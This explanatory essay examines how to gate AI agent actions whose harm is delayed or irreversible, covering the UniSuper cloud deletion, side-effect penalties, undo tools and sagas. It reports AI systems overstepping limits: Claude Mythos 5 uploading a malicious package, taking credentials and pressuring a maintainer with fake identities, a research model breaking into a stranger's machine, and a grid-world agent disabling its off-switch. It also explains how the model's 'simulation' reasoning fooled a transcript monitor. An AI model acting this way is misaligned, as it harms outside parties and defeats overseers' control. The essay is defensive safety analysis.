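Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it said that other advanced models were already better at finding flaws, as ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reported. That is a reasonable standard for a single release, because an attacker who can already get a better tool gains little from a worse one. But the better tools may be on servers whose owners can cut an attacker off,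 while a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep working. As other companies' models improve, the standard also allows each new set of open weights to be more capable than the last, and none of the earlier ones can be withdrawn.

The precaution also makes defenders' work harder. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so a model that is worse at attacks will probably also be worse at helping defenders find flaws.

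The planned order of the release was a precaution too. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers and scheduled the weights for more than a week later. If users discovered a dangerous ability during that time, Moonshot could still restrict the service and keep the weights private.

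## A blank setting that deleted a pension fund's cloud a year later

A delay like Moonshot's is useful only if somebody knows what will happen when it ends. In May 2024, Google deleted a computing environment belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because Google's staff had left a field blank in early 2023.

The environment was a private cloud, a set of computers that Google ran for UniSuper alone. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google's operators set it up with an internal tool because the cloud had to go in a particular place. They followed the company's procedures but left one field blank. The system defaulted to a fixed term of one year, a behavior that Google says was unknown at the time. After the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud.

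Google warns customers before it deletes something at their request. UniSuper got no warning because it hadn't requested this deletion. Google had tied the warning to the customer's request instead of to the deletion itself, so it warned only customers who already knew about the deletion.

Google had retired the internal tool in late 2023 and automated the process. That prevented new mistakes of the same kind, but the one-year term kept running.

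### The outage

UniSuper, which has more than 600,000 members, lost access to its systems on May 2, according to TechSpot. The length of the outage depends on what counts as the end. ITPro's *Google Cloud blames "combination of rare issues" for customer's mysterious outage* reports that members could log in again by May 9, but some balances were out of date. Data Center Dynamics reports that online services were back by May 13, and TechSpot dates the full restoration to May 15. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports that online services were down for nine days.

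The fund had duplicated its systems in two locations to protect against outages, such as a fire or power cut at one of them. But both copies belonged to the same subscription, so deleting it deleted both.

UniSuper also had backups with a different provider. It said at first that its backups at Google were gone, but Google later wrote that those backups had survived and were "instrumental" in the recovery. Either way, the fund recovered because it had copies outside the deleted environment. Without them, the data might have been lost for good. Even with them, staff at both companies worked around the clock for several days to rebuild the systems.

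### How far ahead a check would have to look

When the coding agent erased PocketOS's database, the harm was immediate, and a reviewer would only have had to recognize a deletion. In UniSuper's case, a reviewer would have been judging the creation of a private cloud, which looks harmless and is easy to undo.

A check's horizon is how far into the future it evaluates an action's effects. A gate that simulates the 30 days after each proposed action would approve the setup of UniSuper's private cloud, because the cloud is still running normally on day 30. A gate that simulates 300 days would approve it too. To catch a harm that appears after *D* days, a gate needs a horizon of at least *D* days, but its designer has to choose the horizon without knowing *D*.

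The operators didn't know that the blank setting defaulted to a one-year term, so even a two-year simulation based on their knowledge would have shown the cloud running normally for both years.

An easier check would have been to read back the settings after the system filled in the blanks. A reviewer who saw "delete after one year" next to a pension fund's main systems would probably have objected. This check requires no prediction, because the system has already recorded what it will do. But many delayed harms aren't written down anywhere, and a check can only catch those by predicting them.

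### Relative reachability

AI researchers worked on this problem before today's language-model agents existed. They mostly studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If the agent is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room quickly, it has no reason to walk around a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would also have to think of everything else in the room that the agent might damage.

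Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty instead. At each step, the agent receives

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, and *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison. The function *d* measures how much worse the actual state is than the baseline, and β sets how much this matters. With a suitable β, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

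Their measure is based on what the agent could still bring about. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if the agent can never get there. In between, it can shrink with the number of steps required. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over the set *S* of all possible states:

*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) · Σₛ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0).

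Suppose a room has two vases and a robot that can stand in either of two places. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are intact. If we ignore the number of steps, walking to the other place incurs no penalty, because the robot can walk back. Breaking one vase makes four states unreachable, for a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking both makes six unreachable, for a penalty of 6/8 = 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so after breaking one vase the robot would have no reason to spare the other.

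The choice of baseline turned out to matter as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues compared three:

- The starting state. The agent is penalized for any lasting change, even one it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.
- The state if the agent had never acted. Here the agent may undo its own good work. Rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.
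- The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This is called the stepwise inaction baseline, and it avoided both problems.

### A vase dropped from a tall building

The stepwise baseline handles delayed effects poorly. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise. Once the vase is falling, it will break even if the agent then does nothing.

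To see what happens to the penalty, suppose the agent is a drone that could still catch the vase on the way down:

| Step | What the drone does | Actual result | Result if it had done nothing at this step | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lets go of the vase | Vase falling, can still be caught | Vase in the drone's grip | 0 |
| 2 | Nothing | Vase falling, can still be caught | The same | 0 |
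| 3 | Nothing | Vase broken | The same | 0 |

At step 1, the drone can still return to a state where the vase is intact, so it hasn't lost any reachable states. At step 3, the vase is broken in both columns, and the drone has destroyed it without ever receiving a penalty.

If the drone couldn't catch the vase, relative reachability would count the loss as soon as the drone let go. The measure misses harms that somebody could still prevent but nobody does. The deletion caused by UniSuper's blank field was a harm of this kind, because anyone at Google who knew about the one-year term could presumably have changed it in time.

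The solution is to forecast what happens next if the agent does nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues call this an inaction rollout, and run one from the actual state and another from the baseline. In rollouts that start at step 1, the vase breaks two steps later from the actual state but stays intact from the baseline, so the agent is penalized for letting go. A one-step rollout would still miss the harm because it would end before the vase breaks.

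A long rollout can also give a distant harm too little weight, because later steps count for less. If each step is a day and each day counts 1% less than the day before, a permanent loss that begins after 365 days gets 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%, of the penalty for the same loss today. A designer could weight days more equally, but this would make the agent more sensitive to errors in distant forecasts.

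Rollouts can also leave an agent with no reason to prevent a harm it has set in motion. In another example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for opening the door, because the forecast includes the broken vase. Once the door is open, however, the forecast for doing nothing also includes the broken vase, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door.

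Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted. This gives the agent a reason to close the door, but it can bring back the conveyor-belt problem. The blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) suggests fixing that through the task reward, by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe instead of once for the rescue.

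"Doing nothing" isn't always a sensible baseline either. The 2018 paper points out that a self-driving car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so an agent judged against that baseline wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, an AI agent that maintains servers may have to renew a certificate or pay a bill to prevent an outage.

### Attainable utility preservation

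Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure side effects by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent could expect for goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for less. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

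Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

The agent maximizes its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty, after scaling. The other goals can be random, because a robot that wrecks a factory's equipment becomes worse at many goals, probably including whatever the designers really wanted. In one of the small grid worlds Turner and colleagues used for testing, five random goals were enough.

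The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. This is meant to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch, because doing so would make it better able to pursue almost any goal.

Delay undermined this protection too. In one test, the system shut the agent down unless it disabled the off-switch within two steps. Suppose one of the other goals gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on and, as in the experiments, each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. If the agent disables the switch immediately, this goal is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so the goal is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. Comparing with being shut down instead would have made it about 250.

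The version without forecasts disabled the switch, while the version that looked nine steps ahead left it alone. But looking a couple of steps ahead would have been enough, and that version had a perfect model of a tiny world.

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge is impractical for anything more complex than a grid world. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) got attainable utility preservation to work in much larger game worlds using a single random goal. Even those worlds had simple, fixed rules, unlike the computer systems today's agents work with.

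### What carries over to language-model agents

Language-model agents cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 15.2% of the runs included an unauthorized action, such as a change to the wrong item. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included one. The test scored each run by the record of what the agent did, so it would not detect damage that appeared later.

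*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty. It replaces the goals in that penalty with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and makes the agent more cautious after bad outcomes. A harm that appeared a year later would not make the agent more cautious during that year. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a related measure, an agent's control over its environment, to evaluate agents rather than restrain them.

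*POLAR* applies reversibility more directly, by blocking a call unless it can find further calls that would undo the first. Across six models and three types of simulated customer service, it improved the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations and often made the stronger models worse. It also doesn't simulate the state after the call. A gate like this would probably have approved the creation of UniSuper's private cloud, because deleting the cloud while it was new and empty would have undone the call.

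Another approach is to ask a language model what might go wrong later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes the whole computer's version of Python while setting up a project. The project runs, but programs that depend on the old version break, and fixing them may require reinstalling the system. Before each action, SafePred has a model predict the immediate result and describe any longer-term risk in words. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent has to propose a different action.

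SafePred avoids simulating many steps, because errors build up and something unexpected can change the outcome at any stage. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. But they class all the attacks in one benchmark as short-term risks, so that score is weak evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found less consistent benefits. They compared agents without forecasts to agents that had to revise any action whose forecast looked unsafe. In digital office tasks, the forecasts raised the score for following safety rules by 2.7 to 10.1 points, depending on the model, but also increased the amount of text the models processed more than sixfold. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one model and fell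 for three.

Zhao and colleagues' forecasts covered at most six actions, and predictions of safety problems became substantially worse over the longer horizons. Some of the safety gains persisted even when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider, regardless of the forecast's content.

Little evidence exists about longer delays because most tests are short. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) limits each run to five minutes and 35 turns and acknowledges that it may miss failures that emerge over days. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) covers more time by having agents run a simulated wholesale business, but its delays are still much shorter than a year. If an agent fails to deliver enough stock, customers may order less for several weeks.

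### Remedies that don't need a long forecast

A one-year timer is hard to predict from the action that starts it, but the deletion itself is easy to recognize. Several remedies therefore act at the time of the deletion or afterwards. An important difference between them is what happens if nobody responds:

| Remedy | If nobody responds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before every deletion | The data is lost | Frequent warnings, which people learn to ignore |
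| Soft deletion, which hides data for a set period before erasing it | The data is lost when the period ends | Storage, and data that remains after its owner wants it gone |
| Scheduled deletion that lapses unless someone renews it | The data stays | Forgotten systems that somebody has to pay for |
| Independent copy | The copy stays for as long as the backup policy keeps it | A slow rebuild, and another place from which data can leak |

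A warning should depend on an action's effect, so every deletion should trigger one, whether it came from a customer, an employee, an AI agent or a timer. The check then only has to extend as far ahead as the notice period. Google has moved in this direction. Customers now configure such private clouds themselves, and iTnews reports that this triggers a warning if one is due for deletion. Google also corrected the automatic deletion and checked its other private clouds for the same problem.

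Soft deletion would have worked especially well for UniSuper, because a pension fund quickly notices when its main systems disappear. Even a one-day undo period would probably have been enough. Google lists soft deletion among its usual safeguards, along with advance warnings and human involvement, but it evidently didn't protect this private cloud.

Expiry dates can make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on what expires. If an agent's permission to delete files expires after a week and the operator forgets to renew it, the agent can do less, but if the operator forgets to renew files that expire, the files are lost. A company that wants to clear out unused systems can switch them off at the deadline and erase them only after someone confirms.

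Independent copies are the most valuable remedy for important data because they protect against causes of loss that nobody anticipated. A copy is independent only if no single command, account or timer can delete both it and the original. UniSuper's copy in a second location failed this test, and so did the backups that PocketOS kept on the volume its agent deleted.

None of these remedies would have helped much with SafePred's Python example. Changing the version deletes nothing, so there is no final step to attach a warning to. For harms like that, a forecast or a full snapshot of the machine is still necessary.

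### How an undo period runs out

Suppose an agent asks to delete a customer database at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours, so the gate correctly classifies the action as reversible and approves it. The provider erases the data at 6 p.m. on Sunday. The staff discover the loss at 9 a.m. on Monday, 15 hours too late.

The gate runs only when the agent proposes an action, and nobody proposed one on Sunday. The agent may have finished its task on Friday, in which case a session-level monitor would also have stopped running.

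An undo period therefore has to be longer than the time people need to notice the loss and respond. That may be a few hours for a booking system in constant use, but 30 days gives little protection to tax records that a company opens once a year. A gate that checks only whether an undo exists would treat both cases the same way.

Waghmare and Sufi's format for labeling tools has a field for the undo period, which would let a gate take it into account. They didn't test what happens when the saved copies expire. They did find that reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and that none of the three restored unsaved text from a richer editor. Because recovery can depend on such small details, an operator should test an undo before relying on it.

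*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot before any action that the system classifies as destructive. The snapshot would help with the Friday deletion for as long as the system kept it. Setting up UniSuper's private cloud wouldn't have triggered a snapshot, because the setup didn't look destructive.

Recovery also depends on someone knowing what to restore. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), reversing the consequences of a bad record is the rarest capability in long-running agents. Few systems track which later decisions and actions depended on such a record.

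An operator can keep an undo period from ending unnoticed by requiring separate approval before it expires. Shortly before the provider erases the data, the system would check for another copy. If it found none, it would ask the owner to approve the deletion and keep the data until someone answered. This uses more storage and adds a prompt, but only for data about to be permanently lost. It doesn't help with a change that other people have already built on, which may be impossible to undo long before the deadline.

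## A malicious package that other machines installed

An agent's action can affect outsiders within minutes. In a 2026 security test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. By then, 15 outside machines had installed it, and the model had used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database.

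Anthropic assessed the incident in September 2026, along with three others in which Claude models broke into real systems. All four took place in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models.

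The Mythos 5 session lasted 1,881 actions. The model reached the internet after about 30 of them. By about the 70th it had decided to publish a package, and it spent most of the session trying to do so. It intended the package for its fictional target, but real machines installed it, and one of them leaked its credentials. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

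In its reasoning, the model generally described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic doubts that the evidence justified this. Separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at each tool result on its own and judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled results as real in only three cases. When Anthropic replayed parts of the session with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that they might be real but acted much as before. Only an explicit statement that a machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

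These details come from Anthropic, the company that made the model. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR will initially have eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### What removing the package left in place

Anthropic first wrote that the package was online for about 90 minutes, and corrected this a day later to less than an hour. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) gives about an hour. The exact time makes little difference to the outcome, because removing the package prevented further installations but couldn't reverse what the 15 machines had already done with it or make the leaked credentials secret again.

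Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages in closed-off environments to check them for malware. That was lucky, because such machines should hold little of value. Even so, one of them leaked credentials that gave access to its owner's live database. The owner could replace the credentials, but only after learning of the leak, and replacing them wouldn't undo the access that had already taken place.

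PyPI would have had to act very fast to prevent all this. If the 15 installations had been spread evenly over an hour, one would have happened every four minutes. Scanners that look for new packages were probably faster than that. Anthropic found the incident much later, by searching about 141,000 old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July 2026. Anthropic hasn't disclosed when the package went online, and the AI Incident Database notes only that the incidents it first reported went back as far as April.

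Another attack by the same model shows the value of a check at the receiving end. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. The project's maintainer had to approve the code before it could be added, whereas a new package on PyPI becomes available without anyone's approval. The model created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, but the attack failed.

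### Which checks would have caught it

No per-action gate was running during these tests. Anthropic later ran several of its safeguards on the records of three of the incidents. One was auto mode, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code:

| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes the malicious package | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | 55% |
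| An internal research model breaks into a stranger's system | 7% |

Mythos 5 often responded to a denial by trying something similar, and Anthropic did only limited testing of what would have happened next, so these figures aren't rates of prevention. Anthropic still expects auto mode would have stopped the first two attacks. Uploading malware to a public library is obviously dangerous, so the Mythos 5 incident mainly shows what can happen without a gate.

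Auto mode would have missed the research model's attack. The model worked on its assigned target until the target shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then searched nearby addresses, found other machines and concluded that they were other contestants' targets. The machines actually belonged to strangers, and the model broke into one of them.

Anthropic suggests that auto mode's denial rate was so low because the attack looked unusually like a normal exercise, and the reviewer has instructions not to block the intended activities of such exercises. An attack on a practice machine can use the same commands as an attack on a stranger's machine, so the reviewer can't tell from the command alone who owns the machine. A careful expert with the same information might well have approved the attack too.

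The research model eventually recognized a real company's name and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so an operator couldn't rely on it to notice its own mistake.

Anthropic also tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact, including the agent's reasoning. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as having no real consequences. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. This difference supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's reviewer.

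Unlike a check on each action, reminding the model of its limits lost much of its effect within three turns. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to leave alone any system that its task didn't name. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier.

Anthropic responded mainly by adding controls that act before anything leaves the test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier for Anthropic's own tests. If a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks partners to verify that the environment is sealed before every test, and to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that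 there is no internet access may be false.

Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behavior in these incidents. This is a weak test, because Anthropic built the monitors after it learned of most of the incidents.

### The output commit problem

For decades, engineers who design computers to survive crashes have dealt with a similar difficulty, which they call the output commit problem. A system can return to an earlier state, but it can't take back what it has already sent to the outside world.

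Suppose a cash machine's computer saves its state at 12:00, pays out $100 at 12:01 and crashes at 12:02. It restarts from the saved state, which doesn't include the withdrawal, but the customer still has the money. The usual solution is to record the withdrawal permanently before paying out, but then every payment has to wait for the record to be saved.

This solution keeps the system's records consistent with what it has sent, but it doesn't check whether the system should have sent it. A perfect record of the upload would not have stopped Mythos 5's package from going out. Delaying an agent's output prevents harm only if a person or program examines the output before it is released.

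If PyPI let only security scanners download a package on its first day, ordinary users would be safer. That rule might not have prevented this leak, though, because the 15 machines that installed Mythos 5's package were apparently all scanners. Some machine has to open each new package first, and that machine shouldn't hold any credentials worth stealing.

When a conventional program restarts from a saved state, it can usually repeat a request exactly, so the receiver can recognize the duplicate. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, points out that a restored AI agent tends to write a slightly different request, which the outside service then treats as new. An agent that crashes after paying an invoice might therefore pay it again, and might reuse an approval meant for one payment. To prevent this, the operator can record the result of every irreversible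 call and give the restored agent that result instead of letting it repeat the call.

### Sagas

Restoring an earlier state can do further damage if other people may already have acted on the change. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a database design, in 1987 to avoid this problem, and the "compensable" category is based on it. *POLAR* and several other recent projects have adapted or discussed sagas for AI agents.

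Their problem was that some database transactions take hours. If a database treats a long transaction as a single unit, so that either all of it happens or none of it does, it may have to lock other users out of the affected records until the end. A saga splits the transaction into short steps T₁, T₂, …, T_n that each take effect immediately. Each step T has a compensating step C that offsets it. If the saga has to stop after step *j*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

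T₁, T₂, …, T_j, C_j, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose a flight has 100 free seats. An agent books one as part of a longer trip, and another customer then books two, leaving 97. If the agent's hotel booking fails, restoring the saved count of 100 could let the airline sell the other customer's two seats again. The compensating step adds back only the agent's seat, leaving 98.

The drawback is that others can see and act on each step before the saga is complete. Someone who wanted the last seat may have given up while the agent held it, and canceling the booking doesn't bring that person back. The obvious compensating step for uploading a package is to remove it. But the 15 installations weren't steps in Mythos 5's task, so nobody had prepared compensating steps for them, and only the owners of those machines could repair the damage.

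A well-designed saga therefore leaves any step that can't be offset until as late as possible. For example, an agent that handles refunds should confirm that the refund has gone through before it emails the customer. This order reduces the number of wrong messages, but it doesn't help when the final message is itself the mistake.

*POLAR* describes two systems that apply these ideas to agents. SagaLLM prepares compensating steps while it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, which repairs cloud systems, keeps a list of its actions so that a separate agent can undo them. *Always-On Agents* notes that SagaLLM assumes compensating steps exist and the original state can be reconstructed, which isn't true of an action with irreversible effects outside the system.

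### Labeling 536 tools by how well they can be undone

To decide which actions need approval beforehand, an operator has to know which ones can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes study (November 2026) was meant to provide this information. As mentioned earlier, Sufi's review agreed with only about half of the draft labels it covered. The matches were very uneven:

| Draft label | Tools with this label | Labels reviewed | Labels that matched |
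|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| Restorable | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| Compensable | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| Irreversible | 115 | 34 | 30 |

The review confirmed most of the labels at the two extremes, but it confirmed only 17 of 80 in the three middle classes. The worst result was for "restorable", the label that would let an agent change something first and tell the user afterwards. Of the 31 tools with that label, Sufi moved 15 to "compensable", 10 to "hard to recover" and five to "irreversible". An operator shouldn't rely on a "restorable" label without testing it.

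The draft classes 115 of the 203 tools that change something, or 57%, as irreversible. This is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appear irreversible, because an agent may call a file reader hundreds of times for each time it deletes or publishes something.

### When undo erases a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing a change works in practice. In one experiment, they saved a copy of a file, made an edit on behalf of an agent, and then edited a different paragraph, as a colleague might. Restoring the saved copy erased both edits in all four versions of the file.

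A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. It preserved the colleague's paragraph all four times. When both edits changed the same line, it made no change and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have counted the undo as a success.

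In Git, a system for tracking versions of code, the undo for the agent's commit (a saved set of changes) worked only if that commit was still the latest. After a colleague added another commit, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's work wasn't lost, because the file was still on disk.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so we can't use the results to estimate how often undo fails in ordinary use. The results do show that a good test must check both that the agent's change is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

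### A guard that remembers what the agent has read

Waghmare and Sufi also tested a session-level monitor they call a session guard. Once an agent has read data, the guard requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing simulated office, travel, banking and customer service tasks. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent.

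The attacker's goal was met in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of these to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29. A simpler gate, which treats a call as risky if it changes something and safe if it only reads, would have asked before 18. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have produced 1,904 prompts, nine more than the simpler gate's 1,895.

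All 11 extra catches that make this trade look very good came from the guard's decision to treat opening a web page as a possible disclosure. It does this because a request to a website can send information out as well as bring it back. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading instead, the guard caught 18 of the 29, the same as the simpler gate.

The nine extra prompts also understate the increase in Slack tasks, where the guard made all 11 of its extra catches. In the 21 harmless Slack runs, prompts rose from 34 to 47, or by 38%. The guard asked four fewer times than the simpler gate in office tasks, which brought the overall increase down to nine. A company whose agents often browse the web after reading internal messages should expect an increase closer to 38%.

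A replay also can't show how a person would have answered each prompt. The guard would have prompted for approval at the right moment in all 29 cases, but someone who had already approved dozens of requests might have approved the harmful one too.

### POLAR's search for a way back

POLAR blocks any call that it can't find a way to undo, instead of asking a person to approve it. To make this possible, someone first writes down how each tool's effects can be undone, and POLAR uses these notes to give each undo step a score between 0 and 1. A step that only compensates for the original action gets

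score = *w* × (1 − loss),

where *w* is the writer's confidence in the note and "loss" represents what can't be recovered, such as a cancellation fee. Suppose *w* is 0.95. With a loss of 0.10 the score is 0.855, and with a loss of 0.20 it is 0.76. POLAR's threshold is 0.80, so it would allow the first action and block the second. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and anything with an irreversible outside effect scores zero.

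As the previous section mentioned, POLAR raised the average task score in fewer than half of the combinations tested, and the search for an undo may not have caused those gains. In one test with a small model on airline tasks, *POLAR* restricted the search to exact inverses. The airline notes contained none, so the gate blocked almost every change. The task score still rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 gain with the full method.

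The largest losses were in retail. The gate blocked one model's attempts to process returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times, and that model's average score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The study doesn't establish how many of the blocked calls were legitimate, but it illustrates how a gate that tests only for reversibility can block an action the user wants, such as a justified return.

The task score measures whether the agent completed the customer's request, not how much harm the gate prevented. But an operator would have to expect the gate to prevent a lot of harm to accept the losses in retail.

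### Undo tools for agents

Other designs let the agent act and help the user recover afterwards. *Task-State Governance* presents TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary apps by clicking and typing. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same. For example, when a user postpones a meeting, the calendar entry should change but the flight booking shouldn't. A separate model then checks both conditions from new screenshots instead of relying on the agent's report.

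If the user asks to go back, TaskVM shows which steps it can reverse, which it can only offset and which it can't undo. This is meant to keep users from believing that every step is reversible.

In a test of 36 tasks, TaskVM met every applicable requirement in 21, compared with 18 for an agent that used the same model without TaskVM. It took about 2.2 times as long. TaskVM succeeded in four of its six trials that called for restoring an earlier state. The two comparison agents, which had no restore function, succeeded in none of their eight. TaskVM's success rate in these trials is too low to justify removing an approval step that protects a live database.

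In the user study, the 37 participants felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more with TaskVM than with a chat interface, even though the researchers kept the agent's results the same in both. That extra trust is useful if it reflects a better understanding of what can be undone. But if a rollback button makes people less careful, some will approve actions that it can't reverse.

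There is little evidence of how well recovery works in other systems. *Always-On Agents* examined 435 works on agents' memory and other stored information. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered a way to roll back decisions affected by bad information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took.

These counts depend on how the survey classified each work, and the survey doesn't claim to cover the whole field. But many of its searches were specifically for rollback and related topics, so it probably didn't miss a large body of work on them.

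### Does better undo make strict gates unnecessary?

If undo were good enough, an operator could let an agent act freely and repair its mistakes later. This would help because people approve dangerous prompts when they are tired, and a reviewer can't foresee every way an action might go wrong. A backup works even when nobody saw the problem coming, as it did for UniSuper. Auto mode already lets an agent edit project files without review on the same reasoning.

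But in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, better undo barely reduced the need for approval. They added a simulated system that saved files before the agent changed them, so the guard no longer had to prompt for approval of those changes. Only 15 of 59 additions to files met their conditions for safe recovery. All 15 could be restored exactly, but this removed just one of the 1,904 prompts in harmless runs and 14 of the 765 in runs with an attacker.

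A coding agent that mostly edits private files would benefit more than the office and customer service agents in these recordings, because most of their prompts concerned things that a saved file can't fix, such as messages, bookings and orders.

The Mythos 5 incident is stronger evidence against relying on undo. PyPI successfully removed the malicious package, and did so quickly by most standards, but the harm depended on how quickly other machines installed it. A better removal tool wouldn't have helped unless someone had used it before the first installation.

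Undo can replace approval when the effects stay within systems that the operator controls, the operator is likely to notice a mistake before anyone else builds on it, and someone has tested the recovery. Many agent actions meet these conditions, so better undo should reduce the number of prompts and make it more realistic to ask people to read the rest carefully. For example, a coding agent could write, build and test a package in a private environment without interruption, but would still need a person to inspect the finished package before publishing it.

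## Cash deposits split to stay under a reporting threshold

An inspection before the last step works only if that step is big enough to trigger it. If a company requires a manager's approval for any payment above $10,000, an employee can avoid needing approval for a $12,000 bill by splitting it into two payments of $6,000.

US banks have dealt with this problem for decades. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government, which helps investigators trace money from drug sales, tax evasion and other crimes. The requirement creates a record but doesn't block the transaction. Without a report, investigators may not learn about the money until its owner has moved it out of reach.

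### What a bank has to add up

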